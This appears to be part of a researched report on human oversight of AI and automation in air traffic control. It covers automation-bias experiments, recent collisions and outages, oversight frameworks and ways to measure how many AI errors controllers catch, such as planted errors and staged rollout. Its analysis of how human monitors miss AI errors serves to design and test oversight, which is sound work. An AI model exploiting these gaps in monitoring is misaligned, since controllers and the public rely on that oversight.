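The best recent numbers come from medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%.

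Experience helped a lot, which slightly weakens the older view that experts and novices are equally vulnerable. But when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group followed it or made a different mistake more than half the time. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than a controller who sees one error in 50 shifts.

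In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects people from automation bias. They randomly assigned 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, to two groups. One group received sound advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but its result is consistent with the 2010 review's conclusion that knowing about automation bias doesn't stop it.

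Another 2025 study supports Bainbridge's point about fading skills. Researchers in Poland followed experienced doctors who had started using an AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without it. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so some other change could explain part of the fall. The section "What happens when the control system itself fails?" covers the consequences of fading skills for air traffic.

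Evidence closer to traffic control is more mixed. In a 2024 experiment, people supervised automation that detected conflicts. Those who were better at detecting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, as Bainbridge would have predicted. But manual skill left a substantial part of the differences between people unexplained, so a controller who is excellent at detecting conflicts by hand won't necessarily be good at supervising automation.

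Research on drivers is inconsistent too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often when a partly automated system was driving. But they describe the overall findings, including those on mental workload, as mixed. Automation does not seem to always leave people with too little to do.

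### The Washington collision

Traffic control has long relied on people to catch errors, including their own. Two recent American accidents, neither involving AI, show how an error can get past them even when somebody notices it.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter flew into the path of an airliner that was about to land at Reagan airport. The preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructs the last two minutes. The controller had told the helicopter's crew about the airliner. They replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

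Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the crew again whether they could see the airliner. On the recording, a conflict alarm sounds in the tower as the controller speaks. Three seconds later, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but they may have missed the key words because they were pressing their own transmit button. The crew said again that they had the airliner in sight, but it was night and they were probably looking at a different aircraft.

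The alarm worked and the controller responded to it, but the check that followed failed. The controller asked a question that the crew could sincerely answer wrongly, when an order to turn away would have worked whichever aircraft they were watching. According to Scientific American's early account, the controllers tried to alert both aircraft, but in fact nobody warned the airliner's crew by radio.

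The NTSB also found that between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Nearly all these encounters ended harmlessly, so a controller could reasonably regard them as normal. Only somebody looking at the whole record could see that the route was dangerous. In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the placement of the helicopter route, excessive reliance on pilots to see other aircraft, the failure to act on available data, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the heavy workload in the tower.

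### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport (NTSB, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck*, 2026). Both pilots died. The truck was leading a convoy to another aircraft, where an odour had made flight attendants ill.

The controller cleared the jet to land almost two minutes before giving the truck permission to cross the same runway. The jet was 130 feet above the ground when the truck got permission, according to CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision*. The table gives the cockpit voice recorder timings reported in AVweb's *NTSB: LaGuardia Surface Alert System Did Not Trigger*.

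| Seconds before the recording ended | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | The controller lets the truck cross |
| 9 | The controller first tells the truck to stop |
| 8 | The jet touches down |
| 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again |

The controller, who had about 18 years of experience, caught the error within 11 seconds, which would count as a success in the experiments above. But a correction also has to reach someone who can act on it. CNN reports that the first call was just "stop stop stop", without the truck's name. One of the firefighters heard it but didn't realise it was for them until they were on the runway and saw the jet.

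LaGuardia's surface radar system should warn controllers of such conflicts, but it gave no alarm. The fire trucks had no transponders, so the system couldn't reliably tell the seven vehicles apart or track them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. The FAA had recommended in May 2025 that airports fit transponders to their emergency vehicles. A controller who takes the lack of an alarm to mean that the runway is clear makes the omission error that the laboratory studies describe, although nothing published so far indicates that this controller did.

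Another automatic system worked. Red lights embedded in the taxiway warned the truck's crew not to enter the runway, and AP (2026) reports that the lights stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. The crew had a controller's permission and followed the controller rather than the automatic warning, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

The controller was also handling both runway and ground traffic, while the only other controller in the tower cab coordinated the response to the sick flight attendants. Bloomberg's *Safety System Failed to Alert LaGuardia Tower Before Fatal Crash* adds that the airport had handled 70 flights since 10 p.m., though only 31 were scheduled. The NTSB found in April that staffing was consistent with the schedule. But in August the FAA determined that two other controllers had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers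 left early* (2026). It isn't clear that either would have been in the cab at the time, and the NTSB didn't determine a cause in its preliminary report.

These accidents can't provide a detection rate, because investigators study the errors that led to accidents, not the ones that people caught in time. In both cases, a person noticed a problem with several seconds left, but communicating it took up the remaining time. This suggests that detection rates from experiments where participants only have to press a button leave out the hardest part of the job.

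### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think that the usual response to this evidence, better human oversight, makes matters worse. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can cite human oversight instead of proving that the algorithm is fit for use, and that they also shift responsibility from the people who chose the system to the people who oversee it.

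Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. That seems right for traffic control, given how much the measured rates differ. SMART's managers may well catch most of its bad recommendations, but the FAA has published no figures to confirm it.

His argument fits advisory tools for traffic control less well in one way. Many of the algorithms he considered helped officials make decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, and an agency can often stop using them without immediate danger. If an air traffic organisation removes a conflict aid because controllers rely on it too much, they will miss some of the conflicts it used to catch. It therefore makes sense to compare how the whole system performs with and without the aid.

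The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

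In a later case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was in control. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had given one person the task of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene, and the NTSB blamed the company's poor safety culture as well.

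Operators can still be at fault if Elish is right. Clearing the truck to cross before the LaGuardia collision was a mistake, and a controller later told another pilot, "I messed up." But Elish's argument implies that blaming the controller can end the inquiry before anyone asks why the trucks had no transponders or why one person was handling two frequencies.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to the people who try to solve such problems. They apply her sense of "irony", a solution that makes the problem bigger, to the field's main remedies: training, procedures, design and more automation. For example, a second alarm that warns a controller about the first is easy to add after an accident, but it also gives the controller one more thing to check.

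### What experienced people do catch

Defenders of human oversight can point out that the accident record is a biased sample. When a pilot or controller catches a fault, there is usually no accident, so few people outside the organisation hear about it. Some of the cases that become public are impressive. In October 2008, faulty data led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus to push its nose down twice off the coast of Western Australia. The manoeuvres injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control and landed, and all 315 people on board survived.

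An automation error can cause a crash even after people have successfully dealt with it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim system that was pushing the nose down, and reached Jakarta. But their report on the fault was incomplete, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

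These pilots had advantages that many overseers of AI won't have. They could feel the aircraft pitch down and see the horizon, so they didn't need the computer's data to know that something was wrong. A controller gets no such physical cue from a bad heading.

The design of automation can greatly change how many of its failures people catch. In the 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested automation whose reliability alternated between high and low. Participants caught 82% of its failures, compared with about a third when reliability stayed constant. The participants and the task were much the same in both conditions, so the low rate wasn't a fixed limit of human attention. Nobody would make a collision-warning tool less reliable to keep controllers alert, and Bainbridge had already warned that operators won't trust a computer deliberately made to fail more often. "What makes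 supervision effective, and how can it be tested?" covers safer ways to raise the rate.

The defenders' strongest point may be that people catch errors best when they have information the machine lacks. Boston's engineers, for example, had the real signal plans, and the controller in the first section had heard a pilot's radio call. None of them needed to predict traffic better than the AI. Long experience helps a controller much less if she has only the AI's prediction and a button to accept it.

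## What makes supervision effective, and how can it be tested?

The same controller can be a good or a poor check on an AI, depending on what she knows, how tired she is and how long she has. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. Take the controller from the first section, whose AI proposes a left turn into the path of an aircraft avoiding a storm:

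- *Causal power*: she can change the outcome. A cancel button that does nothing once the instruction has gone to the pilot gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. Here she needs to have heard the pilot's radio call.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
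- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. She may care less about that if her manager judges her by how many aircraft she gets through the sector.

Too little time can undermine both causal power and epistemic access. On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore can't fairly blame a controller for missing an error if it left her without one of these three. Elish makes a similar point about moral crumple zones.

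Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it varies with the task. Their conditions can help a designer see what an arrangement lacks, but they can't show that it works.

Gaube and colleagues break the overseer's job down further, into five conditions. To notice a problem, she needs the relevant information to be available, and she has to detect it and interpret it correctly. To fix the problem, she has to be able to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. If each condition is met in 93% of the cases where the earlier ones were, no single step looks bad, but she prevents the harm in only about 70% of cases (0.93⁵).

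### Measures for a control room

An advisory could come with a short reason and a confidence level, for example "left five degrees, crossing traffic in ten minutes, 90% confident, no pilot reports used". The note about pilot reports would help the controller more than a page of reasoning. The confidence level is useful only if about 90% of the advisories marked 90% are sound. Even then, showing it may not help. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of showing confidence as inconsistent, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect.

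Sterz and colleagues also describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the AI acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions of people and AI more accurate. But a 5% error rate is far too high for instructing aircraft without a check, and the guarantee holds only if new traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the method.

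The AI generates its own reasons and confidence levels, so the controller also needs an independent source of information, such as a second trajectory predictor with its own wind data.

She could also work out her own solution before seeing the AI's. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case first seems to partly counter their tendency to accept the machine's answer, although people like such systems less. Doing this every time would use up most of the time the tool saves. If she did it for one advisory in 20, she would do it ten times in a shift with 200 advisories, which would also give her regular practice.

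Checking 200 advisories at 20 seconds each takes 67 minutes of a shift. That is manageable if they arrive evenly, but checking 60 in one busy hour would take a third of that hour. A control room could cap the number of advisories per hour, or have a supervisor split the sector before the controller reaches the cap.

The controller should be able to switch the tool off without asking permission. Sterz and colleagues warn that if she has to file a report whenever she overrides it, she may accept advisories that she doubts but can't prove wrong. But having to explain herself could also make her more attentive. A reasonable compromise is to ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including acceptances.

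It should also be clear who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. A controller and her supervisor could easily do the same. One possible rule is that the controller decides on each advisory, either of them can switch the tool off, and only the supervisor can switch it back on.

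The evidence for these measures is uneven.

| Measure | Main condition it supports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and confidence level | Epistemic access | Experiments with inconsistent results |
| Training with deliberate errors | Epistemic access | Experiments with inconsistent results |
| Own solution before the AI's | Epistemic access | Experiments in other fields, with a partial benefit |
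| Workload limit | Self-control | Experiments show that competing tasks hurt monitoring, but not where to set the limit |
| Practice without the tool | Causal power and epistemic access | Indirect, from studies of fading skills |
| Independent source of information | Epistemic access | Professional judgement and individual cases |
| Right to switch off | Causal power | Professional judgement |
| Clear responsibilities, reasons for a sample of decisions | Fitting intentions | Professional judgement |

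Professional judgement is good enough for some of these. For example, no experiment is needed to show that a controller can't switch off a tool that has no off switch. Judgement is less reliable on questions of degree, such as how many hours of practice are needed to maintain a skill, and on motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, which is plausible but hard to turn into a requirement.

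### From monitoring to intervention

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight and fill it in for air traffic control. For a controller on duty, it has four steps, which would go roughly like this for the bad left turn:

1. *Monitor.* She watches the AI's predictions and alerts, stays aware of anything unusual, such as an unexpected weather warning, and compares the AI's output with other sources. These include flight strips, which record the instructions each aircraft has received. In this case, the useful comparison is with the radio call.
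2. *Assess the risk.* She asks whether the advisory fits the local airspace and what pilots normally do. She also considers how confident she is in her own judgement, how reliable the AI has been lately and how busy she is.
3. *Decide.* She picks one of the responses listed in the first section. Here she replaces the turn with a descent of 1,000 feet.
4. *Intervene.* She tells the pilot to descend.

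The AI's recent record is a risky thing to rely on in step 2, because dangerous errors may be many shifts apart.

For step 4, Gaube and colleagues only refer back to the options in step 3. At LaGuardia, however, the controller had already decided to stop the fire truck, and the hard part was getting the message to its crew. A control room that uses the template should also specify who must receive the instruction, how the controller will know they understood it, and how long this takes.

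The template's main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents, and its second is late arrivals. Organisations also log AI errors that cause no incident. None of these directly measures how many errors controllers catch, and serious incidents are so rare that a control room with poor oversight could go years without one.

Gaube and colleagues add that a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it. Six weeks of running day and night is about 1,000 hours. An incident-free run of that length shows with 95% confidence only that incidents happen less than about once in 340 hours, by the same method that gave the 3 billion hours in "Why should supervision be stricter where failure can kill?"

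### A sound design without enough people

Many of these measures take up controllers' time, and the United States is short of controllers. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency had 10,693 fully certified controllers in September 2025 and a target of 12,563. The office that handles approaches to New York's airports had 112 against a target of 160. The FAA (2026) announced in May that the national total had risen to about 11,000 by April 2026, with another 4,000 people in training.

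Overtime has filled part of the gap. The overtime rate rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million. The FAA warns that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. A tired controller with an excellent display and full authority to override the AI may still lack the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require.

The size of the shortage also depends on how the FAA sets its staffing target. Cooper reports in *FAA slashes hiring target* that the agency's earlier target was 14,633. By that target, it would have been about 3,900 controllers short in September 2025 instead of 1,900. Much of the difference probably comes from the factor that allows for training, leave and other time away from traffic, which the FAA cut from 2.14 to 1.87. That cut alone would lower the target by about 13%. The controllers' union, NATCA, had no part in the plan and disputes the new staffing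 model, according to FLYING.

An AI tool could require setting aside more time for training. If every controller spent one shift a month practising without the tool, that would take 6% of a 200-shift working year, and the FAA would need about 800 more controllers to handle the same traffic.

According to the FAA's plan, controllers spend only about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic. The FAA expects modern scheduling tools to raise this to more than five, which it says would be enough to meet the target. This could reduce overtime and therefore fatigue. But it would also take up time controllers could use to practise or to review the AI's mistakes, so the FAA would have to set some time aside for that.

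The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026). Hiring will help, but slowly, because certifying a new controller can take more than two years.

Canada has a smaller shortage. CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026) reports that Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control, has more than 2,100 controllers and is about 170 short. It still cut delays caused by staffing and airspace bottlenecks by 85% in a year, partly by rehiring more than 50 retired controllers and paying incentives for busy shifts. Fewer delays don't show whether controllers would have time to check an AI.

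A control room could set a minimum number of staff for using an AI tool, but controllers would then lose the tool on short-staffed nights, when they most want help. On those nights, it would probably be better to keep the functions that need little checking, turn off those that propose actions, and let fewer aircraft into the sector.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets requirements like those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the AI for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors.

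A checklist requires few resources and reveals obvious gaps, but a control room could pass every item even if its controllers missed half of the AI's errors. Experiments can measure how well controllers catch those errors, but they need specialists, and their results may not apply in other settings. It's also unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, for instance by adding the experiment if the checklist gives unclear results. That seems too lenient for traffic control, where it is more worrying if the checklist gives a clear pass but supervisors miss many errors. Severity would be a better criterion, so the organisation should run the experiment whenever an uncaught error could kill people, whatever the checklist shows.

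Traffic control is also easier to test than many other uses of AI, because it is clear whether two aircraft kept their separation. Langer and colleagues note that some requirements have no clear right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Judging whether a controller *ensured* separation is harder, since it takes experts who don't always agree, as the NATS exam showed.

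Asking overseers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for either method. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that caused a visible failure, or defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some carried out checks that were too generic to reveal the problem. A controller's task is very different, but a survey in which controllers say they feel in control, or a log showing that they opened every advisory, could mislead in the same way.

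### Planting errors in a simulator

To measure detection directly, an organisation can plant errors in a simulator. Suppose controllers see 600 advisories in realistic traffic, and experts have made 60 of them dangerously wrong. The controllers don't know which ones, or how many. Their decisions give two rates:

- The *hit rate* is the share of wrong advisories that they stop. If they stop 54 of the 60, it is 90%.
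- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound advisories that they reject. If they reject 27 of the 540, it is 5%.

Both rates matter, because a controller who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate. A hit should count only if the correction reaches the pilot in time.

With only 60 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 80% to 95%, so controllers may miss anywhere from one error in 20 to one in five. If they miss one in five, the AI would have to make errors a quarter as often to achieve the same level of safety as if they missed one in 20. With 540 hits out of 600, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

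This calculation also treats the 60 results as independent. If ten controllers face six errors each and some controllers are much better than others, the results contain less information than 60 independent ones. If they contain only as much information as 30 independent results, the interval widens to about 74 to 97%.

The average hit rate can also hide a serious weakness. The six errors the controller missed might be the only six in which the AI and her display used the same wrong wind data, in which case her hit rate for that kind of error would be zero. Testers therefore need to plant several kinds of error, including advisories that are wrong because of something a pilot said, and report the hit rate for each kind.

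### Why real performance may be worse

People who expect errors look for them. In this test, one advisory in ten is wrong, while a good AI might make one dangerous error in 10,000. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, can show how much this difference might matter.

In the standard version of signal detection theory, each advisory makes the controller suspicious to some degree, and she rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Her suspicion varies randomly, but is higher on average for wrong advisories than for correct ones. If it follows a bell curve with the same spread for both, a hit rate of 90% (wrong advisories rejected) and a false alarm rate of 5% (correct advisories rejected) mean that the two averages are about 2.9 standard deviations apart.

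Now suppose she is just as perceptive at work, but has learned that the AI is nearly always right, so she rejects only one sound advisory in 1,000. Her threshold is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the average for sound advisories and slightly above the average for wrong ones. She catches only about 43% of the errors. Her hit rate can halve without her becoming careless, though the real drop could be smaller or larger.

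Testers can reduce this problem by making errors rarer. With one error in every 100 advisories, a test that includes 60 errors requires 6,000 advisories, or 30 shifts' worth. Testers can also add the errors to routine simulator training without announcing a test.

Another option is to plant errors in live work. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a control room, the software would have to block the false advisory if the controller accepted it, then tell her it was a test. This would test her performance under real conditions and might help keep her alert. But it would add work in a real sector, and a fault in the blocking software could send a deliberately dangerous instruction to a pilot. A simulator seems the better choice until someone has shown that the block is extremely reliable.

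### Running in parallel, then in stages

Before controllers use an AI, the organisation can run it in parallel on live data without showing them its advisories. If it made 20,000 advisories a day and one in 10,000 was dangerous, a month would yield about 60 real errors. Analysts could then put these errors in the simulator, where they would be a fairer test than errors invented by experts.

Conventional software can check each advisory for errors using the wind and pilot reports that came in later, and experts can review the suspicious ones. If the controller did something different from what the AI advised, analysts also have to simulate what would have happened had the advice been followed. Because controllers don't see the advisories during parallel running, it measures only the AI's errors, not how well people catch them.

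The organisation can then release the tool in stages, perhaps starting in one quiet sector where the controller approves every advisory, then moving to busier sectors, and only after that considering a veto arrangement. Before each stage, it should decide what result would stop the expansion. If 10,000 advisories pass without a harmful one reaching a pilot, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below about 1 in 3,300. That might justify adding a second quiet sector, but not switching to a veto in a crowded one.

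Releasing a tool in stages tests it only if the results can delay the next stage. The full results of SMART's 90-day evaluation could not do so. Organisations also need to repeat the simulator test after a major software update, because an improved AI may make fewer of the kinds of errors controllers have learned to spot and more of the kinds they haven't.

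## What happens when the control system itself fails?

A control room needs a plan for when its AI, or the equipment it depends on, stops working. If the traffic has a safe state, the plan is mostly to put the traffic in that state and wait for repairs. Otherwise, people have to keep working in a *degraded mode*, with less equipment than usual and therefore less traffic.

When a control system fails, how much less traffic air traffic controllers can handle depends on which equipment they have lost. The usual minimum separation of 5 nautical miles requires radar. Without it, controllers rely on pilots to report their positions by radio, and a common minimum for aircraft following each other is 10 minutes, or 80 nautical miles at 480 knots. The same route then has room for one-sixteenth of the traffic.

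Aircraft on the ground can wait for an 80-mile gap, but those in the air are already too close together. If one is 10 miles behind another when the radar fails and slows by 30 knots, it needs 2 hours and 20 minutes to drop back the other 70 miles. The controller would instead have one of them climb or descend 1,000 feet, which works as long as there is a free altitude and a working radio. The first few minutes are usually the worst, because the sector still holds a traffic load planned for fully working equipment.

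### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, radar feeds and radio links at American en route centres began to cut in and out. The FAA ordered all departing flights to stay on the ground at 3:54 and lifted the order at 8:15, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The order lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, in The Straits Times, gives "about five hours", which is closer to the time between the first fault and the end of the order.

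A ground stop puts only aircraft still on the ground into a safe state, and about 3,500 were already flying. The failure affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and several facilities that handle airport approaches, but some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), union president Nick Daniels described the manual fallback. A controller whose frequency is cutting out looks for a colleague whose radio can still reach the aircraft, then moves the aircraft to the colleague's frequency.

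McCrory reported in *Air traffic radars and radio frequencies went down ‘simultaneously’* that the FAA also told pilots to follow predetermined holding procedures. By 5:50 p.m., 600 flights had diverted, and 496 of them had returned to their departure airports, according to the live news page *The Latest*. Turning back probably kept many of them from having to fly through several more unreliable centres. At the FAA's request, Europe suspended departures to the United States until midnight Eastern time.

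Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the flights already in the air landed safely, but that doesn't show how much margin the controllers had left. A count of how often aircraft lost separation that afternoon would be a better guide.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though the ground stop didn't cause all of them. The flight tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

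### What caused it?

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave the fullest official account in testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. His testimony drew on a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. On 21 October, one of its technicians tried to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. He came back on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade on the backup copper line. The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded its older equipment.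 A device that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier also seems to have contributed. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites.

Other explanations circulated, and some of them are still in dispute.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing in early December |
|---|---|---|
| A flood of messages overwhelmed the network | FAA and L3Harris | Undisputed |
| Bad installation and configuration caused the flood | Bedford and Duffy | Preliminary finding |
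| Two types of router were incompatible | L3Harris | Disputed by Duffy, who said that the equipment wasn't defective |
| A network update made the system reboot and crash | Unnamed sources of CBS News | Missing from the later official accounts |
| All 22 en route centres had problems | Duffy, on the day | Corrected by the FAA to 17 |
| SMART was involved | Speculation on the day | Rejected by Duffy and by SMART's maker |

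The explanations from Duffy and L3Harris could both be right, since an incompatibility might appear only in certain configurations. The parties also have interests to protect. L3Harris earns about $1 billion a year from the network, and Duffy was asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, said the device worked exactly as configured, according to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*. Logs could help settle this, but L3Harris had not handed them over when Duffy testified on 2 December, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

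The old equipment failed after somebody connected a new device to it, so its age, which officials first blamed, only partly explains the failure.

Duffy ruled out SMART that evening, three days after its nationwide extension, because it has no connection to the two systems that process radar data for controllers, though he couldn't yet have known the cause. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported a similar denial from Air Space Intelligence, the tool's maker. Duffy and the company both had an interest in clearing SMART, but engineers have since traced the flood to Arkansas and Texas, which is much stronger evidence that the tool wasn't responsible.

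The failure is still relevant to AI because of how the FAA and L3Harris introduced the new device. *FAA leader faces Congress* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that technicians had installed the same kind at least 68 times without trouble. By the method used to get the 3 billion hours, 68 successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 23. The plan is to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean three or four more failures, though not all of them would necessarily ground flights nationwide.

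The technician was also working on a Friday afternoon, with thousands of aircraft in the air. The FAA usually does maintenance at its major facilities at night but had allowed daytime work at remote sites, presumably because a fault there seemed unlikely to spread. It says it will reconsider that policy. Installing AI updates at night, when fewer aircraft are flying, would be an easy precaution.

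### The flight plan that stopped Britain

Software can also fail by doing what its designers intended. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the program that processes flight plans for NATS shut down shortly after 8:30 a.m. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent review, which published its final report in November 2024.

The trigger was a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included two points with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in Normandy. The program had to extract the British part of the route. When it searched for the point where the flight left British airspace, it matched Devils Lake instead of Deauville, thousands of miles before the flight entered that airspace. It could not extract a valid route, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers false data. The backup took over, processed the same plan and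 shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

Controllers still had their radar, radios and about four hours of stored flight data, so nobody in the air was in immediate danger. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, which is 15% of the plans needed if there are 400 flights an hour. NATS had to restrict traffic well before the stored data ran out. Engineers restored the program that afternoon, but by then the failure had disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The review put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

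Shutting down was better than sending controllers a false route, but it would have been better to set aside the one confusing plan for a person to examine and keep processing the rest. The program had handled about 15 million plans in five years, which is decent evidence that fewer than 1 in 5 million would cause such a failure. That rate would be excellent if each failure spoiled only one plan, but when a failure stops all of them, it could still mean a national shutdown as often as every 20 months.

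Human help was slow to arrive. The engineer on call was at home, couldn't fix the problem remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the program's manufacturer, whose staff understood the error, for more than four hours. By then, NATS had used up the four hours of safe operation that its stored data allowed.

The British backup didn't help because it ran the same software on the same input. Something similar may have happened in January 2023, when the FAA halted departures after losing the system that sends safety notices to pilots. AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights* reported at the time that the main and backup systems contained the same corrupted file, and the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files. In November 2026, controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines. Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy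 that safety has to survive the failure of several components. Adding components doesn't achieve this if one fault can disable them all.

A controller working by hand is a different kind of backup from software, because a duplicate code in a flight plan won't stop her from working. But she needs a display and a radio that don't depend on whatever has failed.

### When every car asks for help at once

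On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals can't even flash red without electricity, so many went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark junction as an all-way stop.

Waymo's driverless taxis follow the same rule. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a remote human helper to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had cars pull over.

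A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 helpers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once an hour, so about 17 questions come in each minute and the helpers have time to spare. During a power cut, each car asks a new question after nine minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, that would be 111 questions a minute. Because the helpers can answer only 80, the queue grows until about 280 cars are standing still at any moment, each for three and a half minutes.

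A fleet operator that staffed for an ordinary day would have thought it had almost five times as many helpers as it needed. Averages are misleading because a single event prompts all the questions. The same event may also block the streets that a recovery crew would use.

In this example, it would be enough to have about 60 helpers or to have each car ask half as often. Waymo chose something closer to the second option. It said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This removes some of the human oversight, which is reasonable if the confirmations rarely changed what the cars did. Waymo should be able to check this by counting how often a helper told a car not to go.

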